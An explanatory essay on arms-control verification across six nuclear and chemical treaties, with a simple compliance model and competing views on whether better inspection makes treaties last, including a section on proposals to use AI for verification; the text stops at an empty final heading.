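# Arms-control verification and whether better inspection made treaties last

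## What verification is, and how the six treaties stand

Arms-control verification means gathering evidence about a state's weapons and conduct and judging from it whether the state complies with an agreement. In 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, each relied on its own satellites to check the other. Later treaties brought data exchanges, inspectors on foreign missile bases and observation flights. Several of these better-verified treaties have nonetheless ended. Did they end because one side cheated undetected, or for reasons that had little to do with what inspectors could see? The answer also bears on a newer claim that artificial intelligence could make verification so nearly perfect that agreements would hold without enforcement.

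Most of the evidence comes from six cases. The SALT agreements, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, limited American and Soviet long-range missiles, and the companion Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START capped American and Russian long-range forces at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers a side, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The Open Skies Treaty allows its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits all its members except five recognised nuclear powers to do without nuclear weapons, and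 the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons for every member.

### Monitoring, judgment and response

Edward Ifft, a veteran of American arms negotiations, divides verification into three questions in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014): whether illegal activity can be detected, who decides that an activity is illegal, and what the response should be. He regards the first as a rather technical matter and the other two as largely political.

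Monitoring is the collection of facts, such as the number of silos in a photograph or the weight of uranium in a cylinder. In the judgment of compliance, a government or an international body decides whether those facts fit the rules. Verification here means both steps. It does not include the response, which is what the other parties do after finding a violation, such as imposing sanctions, building matching weapons, using force or leaving the treaty. "Enforcement" usually means a response strong enough to make the violator comply.

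In the United States, different officials assess the two parts of verification. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explained that when a president submits a treaty to the Senate, the package must include a formal assessment of verification signed by the Secretary of State. If the Senate asks, the intelligence agencies write a separate assessment of how well they can monitor the treaty.

The judgment takes some discretion because violations differ in kind. Ifft distinguishes acts that defeat the treaty's purpose from incomplete declarations, missed reporting deadlines and mistakes by field commanders who do not know the treaty's details. In its compliance report for 2013, the State Department certified that Russia was complying with New START but acknowledged that the United States had raised questions about how Russia was carrying out the treaty.

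A state that no longer wants to keep a treaty can choose covert cheating, which means secretly breaking the limits while remaining a party, or open exit, which means publicly ending its obligations by withdrawing, suspending the treaty or letting it expire. Monitoring exists to detect covert cheating, and isn't needed to detect open exit because that is already public.

### The tools

Any verification tool negotiators choose must be technically feasible, effective and acceptable to the states that will undergo it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, treats this combination as basic to any successful system.

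The oldest tools in the American-Soviet treaties are **national technical means**, the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state uses to monitor another state without its help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) says that under some of these treaties the two sides used only satellites and presumably spies. SALT I was one of them. The treaties oblige each side not to interfere with the other's means, but none of them defines exactly what those means are. In a 1985 study for the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI, Allan Krass reports that American negotiators usually explained the omission this way: Moscow would not recognise the legitimacy of American listening posts in third countries, and Washington would not accept a definition that left them out. The vagueness also spared both sides a long quarrel over details and left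 room for new technology.

**Data exchange** requires each party to report what it has and where. New START's parties had sent each other more than 3,000 notifications by the time Ifft wrote, three years into the treaty. The reports supply an agreed baseline, without which later reductions are very hard to measure. They also depend on exact definitions. START I, New START's predecessor, contains 124 definitions, and New START contains 90. Even "missile" was hard to define, so the START negotiators sorted missiles into three classes by how crews maintain, store and transport them, and defined each class separately.

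**On-site inspection** is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors, with the host's consent under the treaty. New START allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed systems and eight at sites with non-deployed ones. The host first told the team how many missiles, bombers and warheads the site held, and the team checked those numbers against what it found. Every missile and heavy bomber carried its own serial code, which inspectors could read and record. If the host declared that an object was not a nuclear warhead, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

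That last test, which confirms that an object is not nuclear, requires only that the inspector detect no neutrons. Confirming that an object is a warhead, rather than some other radioactive material, is harder because the inspector must measure properties that could reveal its design. American and Russian inspectors have never had to do this under a treaty, because no treaty has limited warheads in storage.

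**Continuous monitoring at a factory gate** means stationing inspectors permanently outside a plant. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and could check any vehicle leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk needed monitoring because it still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked from the outside like a stage of a banned one.

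**Overflight** is the method of Open Skies. The observing state flies an aircraft with sensors that all members have approved, representatives of the observed state ride along, and any member can obtain the pictures. This gives small countries without spy satellites some of the information that large countries get from theirs.

**Safeguards** are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then measure the material, check that each plant's layout matches its declared design, and watch the plant with surveillance equipment. To find secret facilities, Baker explains, the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services, and it then investigates the suspect sites.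 It investigates far more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that makes such visits politically easier.

The CWC has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks members' declarations and watches them destroy their stocks.

Inspectors can verify declared objects fairly easily, but they have the most trouble finding small things that a state has chosen not to declare. Ifft's examples of these were discovered in ways no treaty had planned. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production became known after a leak killed people nearby.

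### How much verification is enough

No inspector can certify that a country is hiding nothing. Ifft recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large and inspectors had unlimited access. According to the preface to Krass's study, total certainty is unobtainable, so someone has to decide how much evasion would matter militarily.

The American standard is called "effective" verification. Paul Nitze gave it its usual definition in the 1980s, during the INF negotiations. If the other side moves beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States must be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on producing bomb material, quotes this definition.

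Nitze's standard does not require detecting every breach. Suppose a party to New START, already at the cap of 1,550 warheads, had secretly deployed ten more. It would have broken the treaty but enlarged its force by less than one per cent. A verification system that missed the ten could still have been effective by this standard if it would have caught several hundred before they were ready for use. The margin for undetected cheating is smaller when the limit is zero. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, was 440.9 kilograms at the IAEA's last count. The agency's head has said that this could allow as many as ten bombs, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report of November 2026. IAEA guidelines therefore call for inspectors to verify such material every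 month.

Nitze's definition also requires that warning arrive while a response could still help. It does not cover whether anyone will respond.

### Lawful ways out

International law gives a state several ways to leave an arms treaty without breaking it. The most common is a withdrawal clause. The ABM, INF, New START, NPT and CWC clauses let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must state what those events are and give six months' notice under the ABM and INF treaties, or about three months' notice under the other three. NPT and CWC members must also notify the UN Security Council. Open Skies requires only six months' notice, and under all of these clauses the departing state judges its own reasons for leaving.

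The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one, as David Koplow of Georgetown University points out in Krepon (2020), *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*. Presidents have sometimes withdrawn from treaties alone and sometimes with one or both houses of Congress.

A treaty may also expire. New START had a term of ten years and an option to extend for five more, which the parties used in 2021. SALT I's limits on offensive missiles had a term of five years.

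The third route is a response to another party's breach, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, and accepts much of it as customary law. According to the text reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African legal body, if one party to a bilateral treaty materially breaches it, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. If the treaty has many members, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A single member may also suspend its own obligations if one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others, a condition that fits disarmament treaties well.

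The Convention defines a material breach narrowly, as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose (FCDO, 1980). A late data report would hardly qualify. The state alleging the breach must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and normally wait three months before acting. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. After a year without one, either side may take the dispute to a conciliation commission, but the commission's report is not binding. In most cases, no court rules on whether the breach was material unless both sides agree to go to one.

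Termination releases the parties from any further obligation to perform a treaty, while suspension releases them only for as long as it lasts. During a suspension, they must not obstruct the treaty's resumption.

The Convention also allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but this ground is much harder to use than a supreme-interests clause. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused.

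### Three senses of "lasting"

A treaty can last in the sense that it stays legally in force, that its parties observe its limits, or that its inspections continue. New START was in force for exactly fifteen years. The two sides halted its inspections much earlier, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and never resumed them. The evidence on whether the limits were observed is incomplete. NTI reports that the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the central limits, but that, without inspections, the department could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit in its last three annual reports.

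Other treaties combine the three differently. SALT II never entered into force, yet for several years both governments pledged to respect its limits. The CWC is in force, and its inspectors sometimes deal with weapons that a member concealed. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, part of a stock that the Assad government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

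| Treaty | Parties | In force | Means of verification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, with the ABM Treaty, and SALT II | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | SALT I limits on offensive missiles 1972–77; ABM Treaty 1972–2002; SALT II (1979) never | National technical means; SALT II added an agreed count of weapons | Ended |
| INF Treaty | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia and other successor states) | 1988–2019 | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection and factory-gate monitoring (both until 2001) | Ended on US withdrawal, August 2019 |
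| New START | United States, Russia | February 2011 – February 2026 | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection | Expired; no successor |
| Open Skies | 34 states at its height | Since 2002 | Overflight with shared images | In force without the United States (left 2020) and Russia (left 2021) |
| NPT | About 190 states | Since 1970 | IAEA safeguards | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; most inspections in Iran at a halt |
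| CWC | 193 states | Since 1997 | Declarations, on-site inspection by the OPCW | In force; inspections continue |

In June 2021, Vladimir Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia from the Open Skies Treaty (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and the withdrawal took effect that December.

Nothing has replaced New START's limits. In the week the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on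 the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

Iran remains a member of the NPT, but since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 the IAEA has inspected only one facility there, the power reactor at Bushehr. It cannot verify what has become of the enriched uranium. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that in mid-November 2026 members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal. Later that month the chairman of the parliament's national-security committee said that parliament could pass an exit law quickly once the country's leadership decided on one, according to *Fars* (2026), in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

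## The view that good verification makes treaties last

One explanation for why so many arms treaties have ended is that states give up on them because they cannot tell whether the other side is complying. If so, better inspection should make treaties last longer. A government has less reason to arm against the worst case when it can see its rival complying, and less reason to cheat when it expects inspectors to catch it.

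### Restraint without trust

American strategists worked out the theory behind this view around 1960, before Washington and Moscow had signed any limit on their nuclear weapons. Robert Bowie, the director of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, argued in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, that an agreement would be reliable if its terms made compliance "more in the Soviet interest than evasion or violation". He was answering the many Americans who thought such agreements pointless because the Soviet Union would break them. Bowie accepted that Moscow had a record of broken treaties and advised against relying on its good faith, but he thought Soviet leaders could be trusted to pursue their own interests.

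In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay reprinted from the same 1960 issue, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) pointed out that two enemies shared an interest in limiting arms because both could lose a nuclear war. Each gained if neither had much to win by striking first, if false alarms became rarer, and if both stopped buying weapons that merely cancelled each other out. None of this required trust. Schelling compared it to ancient despots who hated each other but exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Such an arrangement would hold together mainly through "the expectation that each will abstain only if the other does".

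In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin treated this reciprocity as the essential feature of arms control, which they saw as cooperation "even between potential enemies". The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the passage in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* and calls its claim the fundamental postulate of the field. He explains that the claim surprised people at the time because Schelling and Halperin saw a shared interest in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

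Reciprocity works only if each side has some idea of what the other is doing. Schelling imagined two countries that each feel safe as long as the enemy has fewer than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest level if they know the true numbers, but otherwise each may feel that it has to keep building. A country with 100 missiles whose enemy has 150 is safe and can stop. But if its intelligence service can say only that the enemy has between 150 and 600, a cautious government will want more than 300, and the enemy will then want more too.

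Schelling did not think that restraint always needed inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 with no signed agreement and no right to inspect, and he judged that both had probably kept to it, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961. He also did not think a limit was worthwhile just because the parties could check it. By 1985 he was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks", as Cameron recounts in *What History Can Teach* (2020). Negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons and neglected technical changes, such as greater accuracy, that could make a first strike more tempting.

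### Inspection as a deterrent

Bowie's Daedalus essay gives the fullest early account of the part inspectors play. He rejected the common demand for "foolproof" inspection and treated inspection as a system of deterrence. Inspection can deter a state that is not certain it would be caught, as long as the state believes that "the odds of discovery are too high to make the attempt worthwhile".

The odds of detection rise with the size and length of the violation. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of noticing a secret missile programme each year, and the programme needs five years to produce usable weapons, the chance that they miss it every year is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. A hidden stock of bomb material is much harder to find, since it takes up little space and needs no continuing activity. Bowie answered that the stock is of little use without missiles or aircraft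 to deliver it, so a treaty can also limit those, which inspectors can watch more easily.

Someone also has to respond to violations. Bowie saw no prospect that the two powers would accept an international agency strong enough to coerce them, so each would have to rely on self-help. The injured party could rearm, gather allies or suspend part of the agreement. He wanted each party to be free to judge suspicious evidence for itself, even if a tribunal existed. A suspected state that faces countermeasures has a reason to prove its innocence, and it can often do that more easily than inspectors can establish the facts.

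The Korean armistice had already worked in roughly this way. The Communist side brought aircraft into North Korea in violation of the armistice, and the United States suspended some of the restrictions on bringing new weapons into South Korea. The precedent is mixed because the armistice stayed in force, but neither side still observed all of its limits.

Bowie thought it might be wise to let any party withdraw at any time, on short notice and without giving a reason, though this is hard to reconcile with the hope of a permanent treaty. He reasoned that the right to withdraw would remind everyone that the agreement depended on continuing self-interest, and that each party would have to remain able to defend itself if the agreement broke down.

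### What inspections taught each side

Ronald Reagan gave this view its slogan in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), when he recited the Russian maxim "trust, but verify". He called the treaty's verification regime the most stringent in history and said the treaty embodied a greater openness about military programmes and forces.

The first inspections followed on 1 July 1988. An American team landed in Moscow and asked to see a missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, while a Soviet team arrived at an air base in California. Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START, described in *New START* (2010) how relations between the teams changed over the next two decades. When inspections under START I began in March 1995, Americans often stood knee-deep in snow for three or four hours while they discussed details of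 procedure with their Russian escorts. Many on both sides had never met their counterparts, and the mood was formal and sometimes adversarial. In time the inspectors adopted a mantra, "It's not personal, it's about the treaty", and each side learned a great deal about the other's forces.

That experience shaped New START, because former inspectors and weapons operators served on both delegations. START I had counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. Under New START, inspectors could pick one deployed missile at a base and count its warheads. A team had four hours after arriving at its point of entry to name the base it wanted to inspect, and the host then had one hour to stop moving missiles, launchers and bombers off the site. A commander with too many warheads on a missile would have had little time to hide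 them, and Gottemoeller says such short notice deters cheating. Russia had listed 35 sites, so the 18 inspections allowed each year could cover about half of them if teams visited no site twice.

The notifications the two governments sent each other also kept them in touch. Gottemoeller told a military symposium in the treaty's first year that officials had been "constantly in communication", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enhancing U.S. Security Through Treaties* (2011).

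Officials made a related argument about the lapse in inspections after START I expired in December 2009, before its successor was ready. In *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia*, its case for bringing the new treaty into force, the State Department complained that the gap had left the United States with only national technical means for the first time since the late 1980s. Gottemoeller warned that if the gap lasted, knowledge of Russian forces would erode and planners would start to assume the worst.

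After New START expired, Michael Elliott, who had represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the treaty talks, explained the process in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). Without inspections, he said, narrow intelligence estimates widen into a range of possibilities, commanders grow more cautious and "probably ask for more stuff", and the budget has to pay for it. This is Schelling's missile example applied to a defence ministry. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, added that a formal agreement gives cheating a meaning that it lacks under an informal understanding, because everyone accepts that a deviation matters.

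These witnesses know what inspectors saw, but they are not neutral. Gottemoeller wrote while the Senate was deciding whether to approve the treaty she had negotiated, and the accounts here of what the Russians learned come from Americans. Their testimony is good evidence that inspection reduces uncertainty and so weakens the case for building more weapons, but much weaker evidence that this knowledge kept either government in a treaty it would otherwise have left.

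### The argument for AI verification

Some writers on AI now treat the nuclear treaties as a precedent for two different ideas. One is to inspect the development of AI, so that countries could agree to limit or slow it. The other is to use AI systems as inspectors for treaties on any subject.

The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a podcast conversation, is about inspecting AI development. Its host, Tristan Harris, believes the biggest obstacle to limiting nuclear weapons was that adversaries could not trust each other's promises, and that verification technology removed that obstacle. He thinks the United States and China face the same obstacle over AI. One guest, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, wants governments to have verification tools ready before they agree on what to limit.

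The other guest, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, says that a network of about 300 monitoring stations made it possible to negotiate a ban on underground nuclear explosions by detecting them. He also describes an X-ray scanner used under the INF Treaty, which measured the diameter of missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the rest of their design. Fist says that people cite the scanner as the key thing that made the treaty possible. Jervis credits changes inside the Soviet Union under Gorbachev more than any advance in technology. Both accounts could be right if the two governments wanted an agreement for other reasons and the scanner then solved a remaining problem.

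Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) also appeals to Reagan's maxim. It argues that verification would let both countries pace AI development without having "to naively trust one another". Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The proposal to use AI as the inspector comes from *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), by two researchers at Forethought, a research organisation. In some cases, the paper says, every decision-maker would be happy with an agreement if they could trust the others to follow it, but they can't, so no agreement is made. The paper suggests that AI could improve monitoring, and that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors "who could be trusted not to leak sensitive information", which would address a state's fear that an inspection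 will give away its secrets. If the systems were robust enough, governments could also empower them to enforce some of a treaty's provisions. The paper covers these ideas in a few lines of a longer list of useful AI applications and gives no design for such an inspector or enforcer.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for coordination could help a small clique gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments carry a further danger, since a machine that can bind a state to a promise could presumably also bind it to a threat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear a race to extort opponents by credibly threatening harm, and they also fear that humanity will "lock in" certain choices before it is wise enough to choose correctly. Bowie's right to withdraw protected against such lock-in, and an AI enforcer that nobody could overrule would take that protection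 away.

Taken to its limit, which is further than any of these writers takes it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Both sides would rather have the agreement, with everyone keeping it, than have no agreement.
2. Fear of covert cheating is what stops them from signing, or what later drives them out.
3. AI could detect cheating almost surely and almost at once.
4. Detection brings a response that makes cheating pointless.
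5. So neither side cheats, neither side fears that the other will, and the agreement holds.

Such an agreement would be **self-enforcing**, meaning that each party would keep it, even with no higher authority to compel compliance, because that party would be better off keeping it than breaking it.

Each premise has some support in the case of AI. In the Center for Humane Technology conversation, Fist reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they would support having the option of a global slowdown or pause. Harris notes that a company that slows down alone just gives up its lead. This fits the premise that everyone would accept a limit if the others did, although the parties to a treaty would be governments, not companies. Egan sees an opportunity for governments too, because after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, American officials spoke of cooperating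 with China on AI safeguards. Near-certain detection is still a forecast, and Egan concedes that there is probably a lot of computing hardware that nobody is tracking.

### The compliance condition

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it puts Bowie's reasoning into symbols that he did not use. Consider a state that decides each year whether to keep a treaty or to cheat in secret. Five quantities matter:

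- *g* is what the state gains from a year of cheating.
- *p* is the chance that the others detect the cheating within the year.
- *r* is the chance that detection brings a response, which here means that the others end the treaty for good.
- *b* is the yearly benefit to the state of keeping the treaty over losing it.
- *δ* (delta) is the weight the state gives to next year relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now.

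A state that cheats gains *g* this year. If the others catch it and respond, it loses *b* next year, *b* again the year after, and so on. Next year's loss counts as δ·b, the following year's as δ²·b, and the whole series adds up to δ·b/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, that is nine times the yearly benefit. But the state suffers this loss only if the others both detect the cheating and respond, and the chance of that is p·r. So the expected loss is p·r multiplied by δ·b/(1 − δ), and cheating does not pay as long as

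**g ≤ δ·p·r·b/(1 − δ)**

This is the compliance condition. The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is the expected loss from cheating. The inequality is the same if the state plans to cheat every year until somebody catches it.

Now let δ = 0.9 and g = 3, so that a year of cheating is worth three years of the treaty's benefits. Let r = 1, meaning that a response is certain, and let b = 1. The right side becomes 9p. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the cheating, the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than 3, so the state gains by cheating. If they have a 50 per cent chance, the expected loss is 4.5 and the state does better to comply. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the chance of detection is one in three. The strongest point in the view's favour is that better inspection alone can turn a treaty worth breaking into one worth keeping,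 without any change in the state's character or intentions.

By the same reasoning, verification could calm fears as well as deter cheating. Each government can work out whether its rival would gain from cheating. If both can see that the other side would not, neither has to rely on the other's word or keep extra weapons in case the other cheats.

Speed also helps because a state caught early has had less time to gain from cheating. Suppose the gain of 3 builds up evenly over the year, and the response to detection stops any further gain. A state caught after one month has gained only 0.25. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it then, its expected gain falls from 3 to about 1.6, the average of 3 and 0.25. The detection rate needed to deter it falls from one in three to about one in four. The effect is even larger for a weapon that is useless until complete, since early detection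 could leave the state with nothing.

However, perfect detection can only raise *p* to 1. The right side is then 9·r·b, and neither *r*, the response, nor *b*, the benefit, depends on how good detection is. Setting *r* at 1 assumes that somebody is sure to impose a penalty that hurts. Fred Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The consequences he examined ranged from the disapproval of world opinion to military measures that go beyond restoring the balance. Setting *b* at 1 assumes that each party still wants the treaty. If *b* falls to zero, the expected loss from cheating is zero at any level of detection, and the state need not cheat in secret because it can give notice and leave.

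## The view that politics and power decide

Many strategists believe that a treaty's survival depends more on politics and power than on the quality of inspection. They differ on which part of the compliance condition fails. Some doubt that governments will punish a violation even when they can prove it. Others think that hostile states never valued the limits, or that a treaty both sides once valued can stop being worth keeping.

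### Detection without a response

Iklé (1961) argued in *After Detection – What?* that a violator that is caught may still escape the consequences. A government planning a violation, he wrote, will think about how to escape both detection and the penalty. It may discourage the other parties from reacting, find a way round their reaction, or absorb it.

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Brad Roberts (2001) goes through the penalties Iklé considered. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he feared that the injured state would drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He had little faith in public outrage, because "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". An international organisation might help governments keep up the pressure, but the violator could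 exploit the organisation's weaknesses.

Military responses had a different problem. The injured state could take what Iklé called restorative measures, such as building the weapons it would have built without the treaty, but these are a poor deterrent to a violator that cares little about losing the treaty. Such a violator gains if it isn't caught, and if it is caught, it is no worse off than before it signed. Iklé summed up the violator's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the injured state must be visibly ready to go further, by spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. A democratic government would need to persuade its citizens that the evidence was sound, and some of them would oppose any military response for fear of nuclear war.

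Under the compliance condition, cheating can pay even when inspectors are certain to catch it. As before, let δ = 0.9, g = 3 and b = 1, but now set the probability of detection, p, to 1. If the violator puts the chance of a response at one in five, then r = 0.2 and the expected loss is 9 × 0.2, or 1.8, which is less than the 3 gained by cheating. Inspectors who caught only one violation in five would deter cheating just as well if their findings always brought a response.

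A harsher penalty can deter cheating even when punishment is unlikely. The response in the model so far is restorative: it ends the treaty, and the violator loses *b* each year. If a punitive response adds a yearly loss *c*, the violator loses *b + c*. With *r* = 0.2, that sum has to reach about 1.67 before cheating is no longer worthwhile. The injured states would therefore have to impose an extra loss equal to two-thirds of the treaty's yearly benefit and maintain it indefinitely.

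Michaela Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, gives further reasons to expect democracies to respond weakly to treaty violations. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute, and favours a larger American nuclear weapons programme and more missile defence. Dodge argues that a government that has celebrated a treaty embarrasses itself by announcing that the other side is breaking it, and may then have to ask voters to support more military spending.

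Dodge's main historical example is Germany after the First World War. For several years the Versailles Treaty gave the victors almost unlimited access to German territory, and Germany broke the treaty's limits anyway. Philip Noel-Baker, a British campaigner for disarmament, concluded that the other powers had lacked the will to enforce the treaty after 1925, and that inspection had not failed. The example strongly supports Iklé's argument, but it is a weaker guide to treaties that both sides chose, because the victors had imposed Versailles on a defeated country.

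Dodge's naval evidence is less clear. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700, 19 per cent more. When questions arose about the ship's size, a senior British naval planner replied that the principal safeguard was the good faith of the signatories. The Admiralty began to grasp the ship's true size only after the Royal Navy had sunk it and questioned the survivors, and at first it rejected its own intelligence service's estimate. Britain may have been reluctant to believe bad news, but it also had no proof that it found convincing, so this was partly a failure of detection.

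Roberts found that by 2001 governments had many more ways to handle violations than Iklé had foreseen, including standing commissions and a role for the UN Security Council. Yet few violators had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Violations of treaties with many members were also harder to handle, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian members in Iraq's. Still, the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures since 1961, and Roberts infers that violations had not seemed bad enough to deter presidents.

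Dodge wants Congress to require every administration to forecast the likely violations of a new treaty and to name a concrete consequence for each. That could raise *r* if the other side believed it. But Dodge concedes that such a document could not bind later governments.

### Limits that a hostile state does not want

The strategist Colin Gray made a more sweeping objection in *House of Cards* (1992). In a line that Dodge quotes from a later book, Gray called the hostility that creates the need for arms control "the very reason why arms control must fail". David Trachtenberg recalls in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that Gray often said arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France. It wants treaties with adversaries, but their aims conflict with its own, so Trachtenberg expects them either to refuse or to sign something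 that does the United States little good.

Dodge extends this argument from signing treaties to keeping them. Dodge argues that leaders buy weapons to achieve political ends, and that an authoritarian government will break a limit once it gets in the way of those ends. A democracy finds it much harder to cheat because it has a legislature and a relatively open government. In Dodge's view, better inspection would not help because it does not change the hostile government's aims. Reagan, who gave the opposite view its slogan, also supplied one for this view when he said that "we're armed because we mistrust each other".

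In the compliance condition, a state that wants to overturn the existing order may gain little from mutual restraint. If *b* is 0.2 and detection and response are both certain, the expected loss from cheating is 1.8, as in Iklé's case, and is below the gain of 3. The remedy is different here, though. A firmer promise to end the treaty can't help, because the response is already certain and the violator hardly values what it would lose. Only a punishment beyond ending the treaty could deter it. A hostile state may also want the forbidden weapons more. If *g* rises to 10, the gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss of 9 even when *b* is 1.

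A good inspection record does not show that a state has given up its ambitions. In *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, Harvey Averch (1963) pointed out that a Soviet Union seeking superiority could rationally accept some well-inspected limits. If new weapons were about to make part of its existing force unnecessary, it could give up that part and comply fully. Other governments would have trouble telling it apart from a state that wanted only stable deterrence.

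Gray's thesis is incomplete because hostility also makes a rival's restraint more valuable. A French promise not to build more missiles would be worth almost nothing to Britain, but a Soviet promise could be worth a great deal to the United States. In the model, hostility raises both the temptation (*g*) and the benefit (*b*). Gray's conclusion follows only if the temptation grows faster than the benefit, which may be true of some enemies but not others.

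Enemies can sign the same treaty for different reasons, without sharing a political goal. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three things governments have sought from treaties: fewer weapons, a more stable balance, and an advantage over the other side. Policymakers have often pursued several at once, and the essay's main example is the Nixon administration's negotiation of the ABM Treaty.

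The most direct evidence against Gray is agreements made when relations were tense. Naomi Egel and Jane Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, observe that the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I during a thaw but negotiated the INF Treaty amid tension. They add that Soviet violations of SALT II and the ABM Treaty neither ended those agreements nor prevented new ones. This claim is better supported for the ABM Treaty than for SALT II, which Reagan announced in 1986 that the United States would no longer observe. Dodge attributes his decision to Soviet violations.

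Dodge counts the INF Treaty as evidence for Gray, because political change under Gorbachev made it possible. The treaty can plausibly be read either way, since relations in 1987 were improving but from a very low point. But if signing a treaty is itself taken as proof that relations had improved, no treaty could count against Gray. A fair test would be to measure hostility beforehand, for example from each government's war plans and threat assessments, and then check whether the treaty limited weapons that the parties still wanted.

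### Treaties that lose their value

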